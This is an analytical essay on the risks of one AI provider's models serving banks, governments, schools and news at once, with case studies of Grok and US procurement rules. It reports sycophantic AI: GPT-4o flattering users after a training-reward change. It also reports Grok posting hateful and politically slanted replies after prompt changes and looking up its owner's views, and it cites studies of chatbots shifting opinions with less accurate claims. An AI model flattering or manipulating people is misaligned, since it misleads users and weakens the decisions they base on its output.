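# Risks of one AI system serving commercial, state and educational roles at once

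## What is shared, and which separations are at stake

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI systems and sell them to almost every kind of institution. The same model can help a bank clerk word a letter about an overdraft, summarise a claimant's file for a benefits officer, and explain fractions to a ten-year-old. The bank wants to earn money within the limits its regulator sets. The benefits office has to treat similar cases the same way, and it answers to a minister and the courts. The school is supposed to care about what the pupil understands. Each institution belongs to a different domain, meaning an area of social life with its own purposes and rules. The four domains that matter most for this subject are commerce, the state, education and the news media.

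Societies deliberately keep these domains partly separate. Teachers are not supposed to take orders from textbook salespeople, and a newspaper that lets a ministry edit its front page soon loses its readers' trust. Critics of the AI industry worry that such separations weaken when one supplier's product does part of the work on both sides. Others reply that electricity companies have served banks and schools for over a century without corrupting either. Who is right depends largely on what exactly the commercial, state and educational users of an AI system share.

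### Weights, prompts and editions

A language model is a computer program that produces text a fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. A company can copy them onto thousands of machines, so the clerk's question and the pupil's may go to two copies of the same file, or to the same machine a second apart. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

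Companies usually adapt a general model, called the base model, for each customer rather than train a new one from scratch. One way is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples. A cheaper way is to write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything. A school's system prompt might tell the model to offer hints and withhold full solutions. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, so deleting the instruction restores the general assistant.

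The provider is the company or public body that trains a model or controls access to it. Providers often sell editions, which are versions meant for one kind of customer, such as a government or a school. NDTV reported in September 2024 that OpenAI's edition for companies had extra features and privacy safeguards, and that OpenAI had passed a million paid users for its "corporate versions", a total that included people at universities. OpenAI (2026) excludes its company and education products from its statistics on consumer use. Editions are commercial categories based on billing, features and data handling. The same model can be behind all of them, so a buyer can learn little about the weights from the label.

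The same model can also run inside a product with a different name. British civil servants use a tool called Consult to sort the public's responses to government consultations. Government staff built the tool, but it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*. GPT-4o was also the standard model in ChatGPT for a long time. A citizen could have used it to draft an objection to a planning rule, and the ministry could then have used the same model to summarise the objections.

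### What two institutions can have in common

If a bank and a school use the same model weights, any fault in the weights reaches both. In spring 2025, an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI traced the fault to changes in how it rewarded the model in training, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) warned that an adviser that learns to please its operator could slowly make a government's decisions worse. If schools and ministries shared a model with this fault, it would praise pupils' muddled essays and officials' muddled plans at the same time.

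If one provider supplies a large model to the bank and a small, cheap one to the school, the two models may make different mistakes. But one board still sets the policy for both, and one government has jurisdiction over the company. If the provider goes bankrupt, both customers lose service at the same time.

Buying from separate providers removes that common point of control, but it may do less to prevent shared mistakes. Most leading models use variations of one architecture, the transformer, and developers train them on overlapping collections of internet text and tune them by similar methods. prue therefore predicts that models from rival laboratories will share blind spots. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that share components. They fear correlated failure, in which models fail together more often than they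 would if their failures were independent. prue doesn't measure this, but researchers have since measured how often models err together in hiring and other areas.

The differences matter because a remedy for one kind of sameness can leave another in place. A ministry that signs up a second provider can keep working if the first cuts it off, but both models may misread the same document. If a bank and a school run identical copies of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, no company can switch the copies off, but they will share every flaw. A fine-tuned school edition might correct a fault in how the model teaches fractions while leaving the provider with as much control over the school as before.

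AI models also share hardware. As prue notes, most advanced models run on chips from one company, Nvidia, so a fault in those chips' software could affect rival models at once. As a precedent, prue cites the US Department of Defense, which from the 1960s through the 1980s required that at least two separate plants be able to make its critical electronic components.

### The same providers in every domain

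By OpenAI's count, more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Many of them use it in more than one domain, such as clerical work and homework, without any institution deciding that they should. In a sample of consumer accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that people six months after signing up had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried.

The table below shows where five large providers have a product, an agreement or a visible use in each domain. Its government column covers US federal agencies and mostly follows *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", now the agency's term for AI. *Buy SI* has no separate row for Microsoft, but the trade publication MeriTalk names Microsoft among the companies with agreements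 under the same purchasing programme.

| Provider | Business | US government | Education | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage until December 2028 | ChatGPT Edu for universities; a programme for national governments | Licences from publishers, among them the Associated Press |
| Google | Gemini in its office software | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | Gemini in Google Classroom | An Associated Press feed for the Gemini chatbot |
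| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage until January 2029 | Claude for Education, for universities | Answers about current events through web search |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An agreement under the same programme | Copilot in its school and university software | News summaries in Copilot |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | Grok for companies | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | Grok in El Salvador's schools | Answers about current events on the social network X |

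The entries differ a lot in significance. A place on a government price list shows that an agency can buy the product, but not how many officials use it. The news column includes both licences for journalism and chatbots that answer questions about the day's events, and neither means that a newsroom has handed its editing to a model. The five rows also don't represent five independent sets of weights, because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's in 2025. Still, every provider appears in all four domains.

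### The one-dollar deals

Low prices help explain why the government column filled up so fast. In 2025 GSA started OneGov, a programme that negotiates software purchases for the whole federal government. That August, OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT for a dollar a year (Government Executive, *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*, 2025). The same month, GSA (2025) announced Google's offer, which cost $0.47 per agency. Anthropic also charged a dollar, according to *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform* (Fox Business).

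A GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) said that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI tools, making them available to about 3.4 million people. Availability overstates use. OpenAI told FedScoop that it had over a million users across federal, state and local government combined.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argued that the low price hid the real one, because staff build their routines around a tool and, when the promotion ends, the agency has to pay for the licence or unwind months of habit. Tillipman called this behavioural lock-in, as distinct from technical lock-in, where files will not open in a rival's program. US purchasing rules include a warning to agencies about suppliers that bid below cost to win a first contract. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal,"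 Tillipman wrote. GSA's Laura Stanton took nearly the opposite view of leverage, saying that agencies that buy separately end up with different terms and duplicate purchases, and never negotiate with the government's full buying power.

The renewals so far give each of them something. OpenAI's new agreement took effect on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. It replaces the one-dollar fee with half-price usage, and GSA says there is no access fee or minimum order. It also lets courts, legislatures, states, local governments and tribes buy. Anthropic also moved to a discount on usage, while Google kept its old price for a few more months. So the government kept some bargaining power, but it has exchanged a token fee for charges based on usage, which GSA warns in its own buying advice can grow quickly. It remains unclear how hard it would be for an agency to leave a supplier, since none of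 these prices measures that.

The discount in the OpenAI agreement covers models both in ordinary hosting and in hosting that has passed FedRAMP, the federal security review. A government edition can therefore differ from a commercial one mainly in where the model runs.

### Walzer's walls

This is troubling only if the domains ought to be separate. The best-known argument that they should be comes from the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, whose essay "Liberalism and the Art of Separation" (1984) described liberalism as a way of drawing lines through a society that had once had few. *Between Liberalism and Leftism*, the New York Sun's review of Walzer's collected essays, quotes the central sentence: "liberalism is a world of walls, and each one creates a new liberty." Separating religion from government, for example, frees worship from official control and officials from the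 control of priests. Other walls divide the university from the church, the state from the market, and public from private life. Walzer thought liberals had stopped too soon, because they had limited the state's power over the market but done much less to limit the power of private wealth in politics.

The theory comes from Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which divides social life into spheres, each built around a good such as health, schooling, money or political office. Walzer argues that each good should be distributed according to people's shared understanding of it. Medical care should go to those who need it and office to those who merit it, while money changes hands by free exchange. He accepts some inequality within a sphere, so a good shopkeeper may grow richer than a bad one. The inequality becomes unjust when the shopkeeper's money also buys a judge or a better place in the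 queue for surgery.

Walzer accordingly separates monopoly from dominance. A person who controls a good within its own sphere has a monopoly. A good is dominant when people who have it can also command goods in other spheres, whatever those spheres' own rules of distribution require. Walzer thought reformers worried too much about monopoly and too little about dominance. The book's example is George Pullman, the maker of railway sleeping cars, who built a town around his factory. According to a summary in The New York Review of Books, Pullman tried to turn success in the market into control over politics and citizenship. A rival sleeping-car company would have weakened his position in the market without giving the residents a vote. In 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ordered Pullman's company to sell the town.

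The distinction is useful for AI because competition, the usual answer to powerful technology firms, can prevent monopoly without preventing dominance. Imagine ten equal providers, each serving banks, ministries and schools. None has a monopoly, but skill at training models could win all ten a say in how children learn and how officials decide, which Walzer's theory would count as dominance. If a single provider instead controlled the whole market for bank software and sold nothing else, banks would have reason to complain to the competition authorities, but schools would be unaffected.

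Tamar Sharon, a philosopher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, applied Walzer to technology firms before chatbots were common, mainly using the case of digital contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced software that let phones record which other phones had been nearby, so that people could learn if they had been near someone infected. Privacy experts praised it because the records stayed on each phone instead of going to a central government database. France wanted a central database, but French officials reported that the companies refused to support one. A representative of Latvia's government said talks with the companies ran into a "Silicon Valley-built brick wall". Sharon argued in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020) that the firms had turned a legitimate advantage, their expertise in phones, into an illegitimate one, the power to decide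 how democracies run public health.

Sharon also worried about the loss of expertise. Human contact tracers ask what two people were doing and for how long, and they build the trust that persuades people to quarantine. Bluetooth signals pass through walls, so a phone can record a contact that no epidemiologist would count. Sharon argued that as institutions hand such work to technology firms, they come to depend on those firms for essential services, and the technology's values, such as speed and efficiency, displace those of the profession.

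The case is strong evidence that the companies made the decision, but weaker evidence that they decided badly. European academics and several EU bodies had campaigned for the same design that the companies insisted on. A large state could also refuse, as France did by building its own system, though that system worked less smoothly with the phones' operating systems than other countries' did. Latvia, a smaller state, had less room to refuse.

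Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), in *Sphere transgressions*, propose adding a sphere of digital goods to those Walzer named. In it, firms gain their position mainly by merit, and digital expertise then becomes a dominant good because hospitals, schools and farms all want it. Stevens and colleagues stress that demand deserves as much scrutiny as supply, since nobody forced the hospitals to seek this expertise. They also separate digitalisation from commerce, because a free tool that earns its maker nothing can still change what counts as good teaching. Their example from education is a certificate that Google gives schools for "outstanding" use of its education products.

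### The case for one tool everywhere

The obvious objection is that many things cross every boundary Walzer drew. Courts and casinos use the same electricity grid. One mill can supply paper to a ministry and to a newspaper that criticizes it. Banks, hospitals and schools all run Windows, and few people think that buying an operating system threatens schools' independence.

There are good reasons to share one model across domains. Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and a provider that spreads the cost over millions of customers can offer a small school a price it could never get alone. A separate model for every domain would mean much higher prices or much weaker models, which would hurt pupils and benefits claimants. Shared tools also get more testing, so a fault found at a bank may be fixed before it affects a hospital.

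Stevens and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that the digital may not be a sphere at all but something that runs through the whole of society. They leave the question open and defend their separate sphere only as a useful way of bringing risks into view. If digital skill is like literacy, which every domain needs, then supplying it everywhere is not an illegitimate crossing between spheres. The charge of dominance also requires that the supplier gain a say over what the school teaches or what the ministry decides. Sharon's other work is compatible with this requirement. *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (Sharon, 2021) rejects a simple opposition between the market and everything else, and asks which crossings do harm and which might do good. In a 2022 talk, Sharon proposed treating a crossing as a "red flag" that calls for a closer look, according to a summary by the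 University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study (2022). This weaker version of the argument is easier to defend, and it leaves the question of whether a particular crossing does harm to be settled by evidence.

The comparison with paper and electricity is also only partly reassuring, because even neutral supplies can spread problems across domains. Mexico's government controlled the supply of newsprint for decades through the company PIPSA, and newspapers knew that it could cut off their paper. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. Societies have mostly dealt with such risks through backup generators and duties to serve every customer on equal terms, rather than by building separate grids for courts and businesses. If AI models are like electricity, the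 same approach is probably right for them.

AI models differ from paper in an important way, since they write the content themselves. A model produces the explanation a pupil reads and the summary a benefits officer acts on, and its provider can change the character of both by retraining it. Operating systems fall somewhere in between, since their makers choose the defaults but the systems do not write explanations or grade essays.

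### How trouble crosses from one domain to another

Four routes are worth keeping apart, because they depend on different kinds of sameness.

Two institutions can make the same error because they use models with the same weights, or different models that learned from similar data. Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of irregular income. A bank clerk relies on its summary and refuses a loan, and the next week a benefits officer refuses the same applicant's claim for the same reason. When two people judge a case separately, the second can catch the first one's mistake, but here both relied on the same misreading.

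An outage, a court order or a quarrel between the provider and a government can also cut off a service for everyone at once. A second provider or a downloaded open-weight model helps in that case, but using models with different weights does not if one company serves them all. Buyers can create the same weakness by letting their contracts with separate suppliers expire together. Before the renewals, FedScoop reported that the OneGov deals with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all due to expire in September 2026.

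Pressure on the provider is the route closest to Walzer's idea of dominance. Maintaining one base model costs less than maintaining four, so a change that a provider makes for its most important customer may reach all the others. A defence ministry that wants fewer refusals may therefore affect the model used in schools without intending to. Defence contracts are large enough to matter to providers. Privacy International cites Pentagon contracts of $200 million each for several AI companies. An owner can apply the same pressure more easily, since it does not have to threaten to take its business elsewhere. Training the school model separately would prevent accidental spillover from a change made for another customer, but it would not stop an owner who wanted to change both models.

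Finally, information given in one setting can reach another. What a pupil confides to a homework helper could turn up in a later model's training data, or an employer's secrets could leak from storage that the provider also uses for other customers. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, drawing on Walzer, argued that privacy consists largely in keeping information within the context where people gave it. Contracts protect against this risk better than against the others. GSA says its agreement with OpenAI includes terms to protect government data, though Privacy International objects that the public still cannot see how data is stored and processed in many government AI tools. Even perfect data protection would leave the other risks in place, and Stevens and colleagues think it can increase them, because an institution satisfied about privacy may stop asking questions. For example, the contact-tracing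 software kept its records on people's own phones, but Apple and Google still set the terms for Latvia.

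## Grok on a social network, in government and in schools

The chatbot Grok is the clearest case of one model family offered in all four domains. Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, put it on the social network X, where anyone can tag it under a post and get a public reply. People often ask it whether a piece of news is true. xAI bought X in March 2025, so one company owned both the network and the chatbot. By the end of that year xAI had also sold Grok to the US military and to civilian agencies, and had agreed to supply it to El Salvador's public schools. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and a large defence contractor, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business is now called SpaceXAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI pitched its July model, Grok 4.5, more as a tool for coding and office tasks than as a consumer chatbot.

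### What the US government bought

The military was the first to buy, and on 14 July 2025 xAI won one of the Pentagon's $200 million AI contracts, alongside Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). xAI also launched Grok for Government, a suite of commercial products that included the new Grok 4, and promised custom models for some national security and research customers, according to Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies*. In September, GSA (2025) added Grok to OneGov. The 42-cent agreement covers Grok 4 and a faster version, Grok 4 Fast, and xAI promised engineers to help agencies install them.

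Few civilian agencies took up the offer. The government's 2025 inventory lists more than 400 uses of AI that name a supplier. Three involved Grok, 234 OpenAI's technology, 33 Google's and 26 Anthropic's, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026). The count is rough because many agencies left the supplier's name blank, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting machines, was one of the agencies testing Grok. Grok lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had not met the requirements.

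The inventory excludes the Pentagon, which went further. In February 2026 xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for any lawful purpose, terms that Anthropic had refused (Axios, *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). The Pentagon had also planned to add Grok early that year to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform for about three million people. It did not do so until 31 August, the same day it added ChatGPT (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Vincent names the supplier as Starshield AI, which resembles the name of SpaceX's military satellite business.

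These purchases continued despite scandals on X. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the military's networks, while governments abroad were protesting about sexualised images Grok had made for X users. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited an estimate of more than three million such images, including over 23,000 of children. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency had found security concerns in Grok that it had not found in other models. The Pentagon may have judged the military product separately from Grok on X, or it may have ignored a warning about how carefully xAI tests its models. Warren asked Hegseth to describe any tests the department had run.

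### El Salvador's schools

On 11 December 2025 xAI (2025) announced a partnership with El Salvador's government to bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. xAI promised tutoring that fits the curriculum and adjusts to each pupil's pace. The partners would develop the system together and produce "new methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" for classrooms around the world. President Nayib Bukele called the country a "testbed". The schools would therefore supply xAI with material as well as receive a service, but xAI did not say whether the datasets would include pupils' conversations.

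A year later it is hard to tell how much of this exists. In April 2026 the programme was still "expected to reach" its 5,000 schools, according to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026). *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (Martínez, 2026) reports that in August Bukele replied to a post by Musk about Grok in Salvadoran education by promising "fantastic news".

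Not all Salvadoran pupils with AI tutors should be counted as Grok users. A reform supported by the World Bank is bringing virtual tutors to 1,000 schools and aims to reach about 500,000 pupils, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). The reform began with ten schools in 2024, a year before the xAI agreement, so its first stage cannot have depended on that agreement.

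Learning results are just as hard to attribute to Grok. Bukele told critics that results from 171 schools came from a pilot and did not represent the national average (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). Those schools combined technology with teacher training and new teaching methods (Graterol, *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”*), so even a large improvement would not show how much the software had contributed, regardless of who supplied it.

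### Unprompted remarks about South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt in a way that, xAI later said, "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Users who asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right claim that Musk had helped to spread. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. The replies were worded almost identically, so she concluded that someone had written the answer in by hand. *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (Arab News, 2025) reports that xAI made fixes the same day and that the replies seemed to have stopped by the next.

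xAI did not name the employee, who it said had got round its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also promised to block unreviewed changes and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. One of the instructions it then published told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media. The only public version of the faulty instruction came from Grok itself. That is weak evidence, because a model can make up an instruction when a user asks for one.

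xAI had given a similar explanation in February. Grok had been listing Musk and Donald Trump among the main sources of misinformation on X, until someone at xAI changed the prompt to protect them. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and removed the instruction, but Grok's answers on the subject stayed softer, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In April, testers found that the old criticism had gone, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering Grok by other means, such as fine-tuning. When someone called for openness about those means too, an xAI engineer replied, "Good point."

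### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend, after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI changed Grok's public instructions again. It told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were substantiated, according to Fortune (2025).

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that feeds the Grok bot on X. The update restored instructions that the company had meant to retire. The next day Grok posted praise for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the bot sixteen hours after the update began.

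xAI's statement, which takes up much of Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), blames three of the old instructions. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, xAI concluded, these lines made Grok join in. The company removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new system prompt. It did not say who had made the update.

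xAI's explanation fits the posts that echoed other users, but Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. xAI also blamed the retired lines rather than the public instruction added a few days earlier, although both encouraged Grok to be politically incorrect. If xAI's account is right, publishing the system prompt, the main reform in May, would not have prevented the fault, because other code could still add instructions to the prompt.

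### Whether other customers had the same Grok

Neither incident could have affected Salvadoran classrooms or agencies using the 42-cent agreement, because both deals came later. X was also running an older model, Grok 3, which xAI replaced with Grok 4 on 9 July, according to PolitiFact. Some officials may have used Grok informally before then. Reuters reported that Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, told Department of Homeland Security staff to use Grok although the department had not approved it.

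It is less clear what customers have received since. The agencies bought Grok 4, which shares its name with the model xAI sold to the public, but neither GSA nor xAI said when announcing the deal whether the weights were identical or who would write the system prompt. xAI did not name a version for El Salvador. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, referred to a specialised "Grok Gov Model" in sworn testimony in June 2026, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*. The name could mean separately trained weights, or the commercial weights with different instructions. The Pentagon's security clearance for Grok on GenAI.mil does not show which, because it concerns how the system stores and processes sensitive data.

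xAI's explanation of the July incident is also the best argument that separate instructions can contain such trouble. The company called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The faulty lines told Grok how to answer posts on X. A mathematics tutor with the same weights and its own system prompt would have had no such lines and no hateful thread to imitate. The same reasoning covers the May incident, provided that the employee changed only the prompt for X.

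Grok 4 showed the limits of this defence within days. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched for what Musk had said about it. According to Willison (2025), xAI explained that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own and looked for its maker's views instead. xAI added an instruction against this, but also wrote that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025). If the behaviour came from the weights, a school or government edition with web search could have had it too, until someone noticed and wrote a similar instruction.

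The new model also repeated part of the old incident. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. xAI had retired the old instructions and replaced the weights, but records of Grok 3's posts were still online.

Separate instructions would probably have contained most of what happened on 14 May and 8 July, but they protect less against faults in the weights or in search results. How far providers can make editions differ in more than their instructions is both an engineering and a legal question.

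### Whether a slanted assistant changes people's minds

A mild political slant in Grok's answers is harder to notice than praise of Hitler. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under successive sets of instructions. The Decoder reported that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left, which suggests that a prompt cannot easily override everything a model has learned.

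*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, by Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025), reports the experiment closest to this situation. The researchers gave each of 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that leaned left, leaned right or stayed neutral. Participants discussed little-known policy questions with it, or asked its advice on dividing a city's budget among four services. People from both parties moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it leaned against their party. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less. The sample was small, and people rarely hold firm views on obscure policies, so the result may not apply to abortion or immigration. It may apply better to pupils, who meet most subjects for the first time.

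In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger set of experiments on how far chatbots instructed to persuade can shift people's opinions. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after a conversation with a model. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by an average of 15.9 points compared with a control group, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its prompt did so by up to 27%, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. In one of the experiments, more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

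These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of how much Grok changes the views of someone scrolling through X, because the participants had agreed to take part and stayed for the conversation, and the models argued for one side throughout. Effects were smaller when the subject was a familiar candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

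An assistant can also influence people who never ask it for an opinion. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) had people write about public questions while an assistant suggested slanted completions for their sentences. Across two experiments with 2,582 participants, the writers' own attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice the slant. Warning them before or after the task made no clear difference, so a notice at the top of the screen might not protect students. But none of these experiments followed children or tested the effect over a school year, when teachers and classmates would also influence students' views.

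### Other chatbots on news and voting

A chatbot can mislead people about public affairs even if no one has changed its instructions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants news questions in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had missing, misleading or wrongly credited sources, and 20% had major errors of fact, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

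The test did not include Grok, so it cannot show whether Grok is worse than its rivals at reporting the news. It also dates from mid-2025, and all four companies have since replaced their models. Newer models still make mistakes. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

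Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers rather than the consumer website. Like xAI in July 2025, it blamed the layer around the model. The nonprofit said it got comparable results through the website. If Anthropic is right, a city that builds a voter helpline on the developer interface could get the same model without the safeguards that make it safe for voters. Those safeguards also did little for people on the website if the nonprofit is right.

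## The US rule that government must buy politically neutral AI

xAI rewrote Grok's instructions after its owner complained about the chatbot's politics. A big customer can press for that kind of change too. Since 2025 the US government has made political neutrality a condition for the language models it buys. That condition could also change what banks, newspapers and schools get.

### What federal buyers must ask for

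On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Under it, federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The only dogma the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

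The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. The generator was recognisably Google's Gemini, which Google stopped from drawing people for a time in 2024. The order applies only to AI that agencies buy, although this example was a product for the public.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out how agencies should apply the order. Russell Vought, who directs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued the guidance on 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts at once and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office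 renews it.

Every seller must provide an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model (such as a "model card"), user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. For riskier uses, an agency can also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests, a list of what the filters block, and an account of any training done abroad. It can ask what the developer changed to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including a state government such as California's. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

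If a seller breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system. Vought also told agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so a company that knowingly lies about meeting them in order to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Still, most of the evidence of compliance comes from the seller. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

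### The provider's choice

The cheapest response for a provider is to write a system prompt for government customers, which leaves the school's assistant unchanged. The order makes this easier by letting companies meet part of the neutrality principle through disclosure, for example by showing the buyer the system prompt. But prompts only partly control a model's answers, as xAI found when Grok's answers on abortion kept leaning left. Agencies that build software on a provider's developer interface may also write their own prompts, in which case the provider's changes reach them only through the model's weights.

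A government edition with its own fine-tuned weights changes the model more deeply, without affecting other users. Anthropic already makes separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security agencies. But the provider has to tune and test two models at every release, and frontier providers now release several a year. It cannot assume that safety test results for the public model hold for the government one, because fine-tuning on one subject can change behaviour on others.

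Changing the model for everyone takes only one round of training and testing, but the cost also depends on how other customers react. Suppose a separate edition would cost $30 million a year, and changing the shared model would drive away customers worth $5 million. The provider would save money by changing the shared model, and pupils in Ohio would get answers shaped by a federal contract even though no school board had discussed the change. If the change would drive away $300 million of business instead, the separate edition would be cheaper.

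Spillover is therefore most likely when the change is mild or popular. Few customers would leave because an AI system depicted Vikings accurately. Applying a change to every customer would be much more expensive if it meant playing down research that hospitals rely on or breaking another country's law, so a provider has most reason to pay for a separate edition in those cases.

The leading providers have mostly worked on their public models. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 prompts and reported roughly 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. A month later Anthropic published a test that compares a model's replies to matching requests from opposite political sides. It said it was using both the system prompt and training to make Claude even-handed. The timing doesn't prove that the order caused this work, since a company that sells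 to both Democrats and Republicans has its own reasons to want an even-handed assistant.

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

GSA runs the OneGov deals and the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue from which agencies buy commercial products, so its standard terms matter far outside the agency. It issued a first draft of an AI clause on 6 March 2026, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

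That draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was stricter than the order in one respect, because it left out the exception for judgments that users request or can easily see. It also barred systems from refusing government requests because of their makers' own policies, and claimed a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", much as the Pentagon was demanding of Anthropic. But GSA added that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, and it planned to test each system as configured for government users. Both provisions suggest that GSA expected companies to adjust the government's version without changing the shared model.

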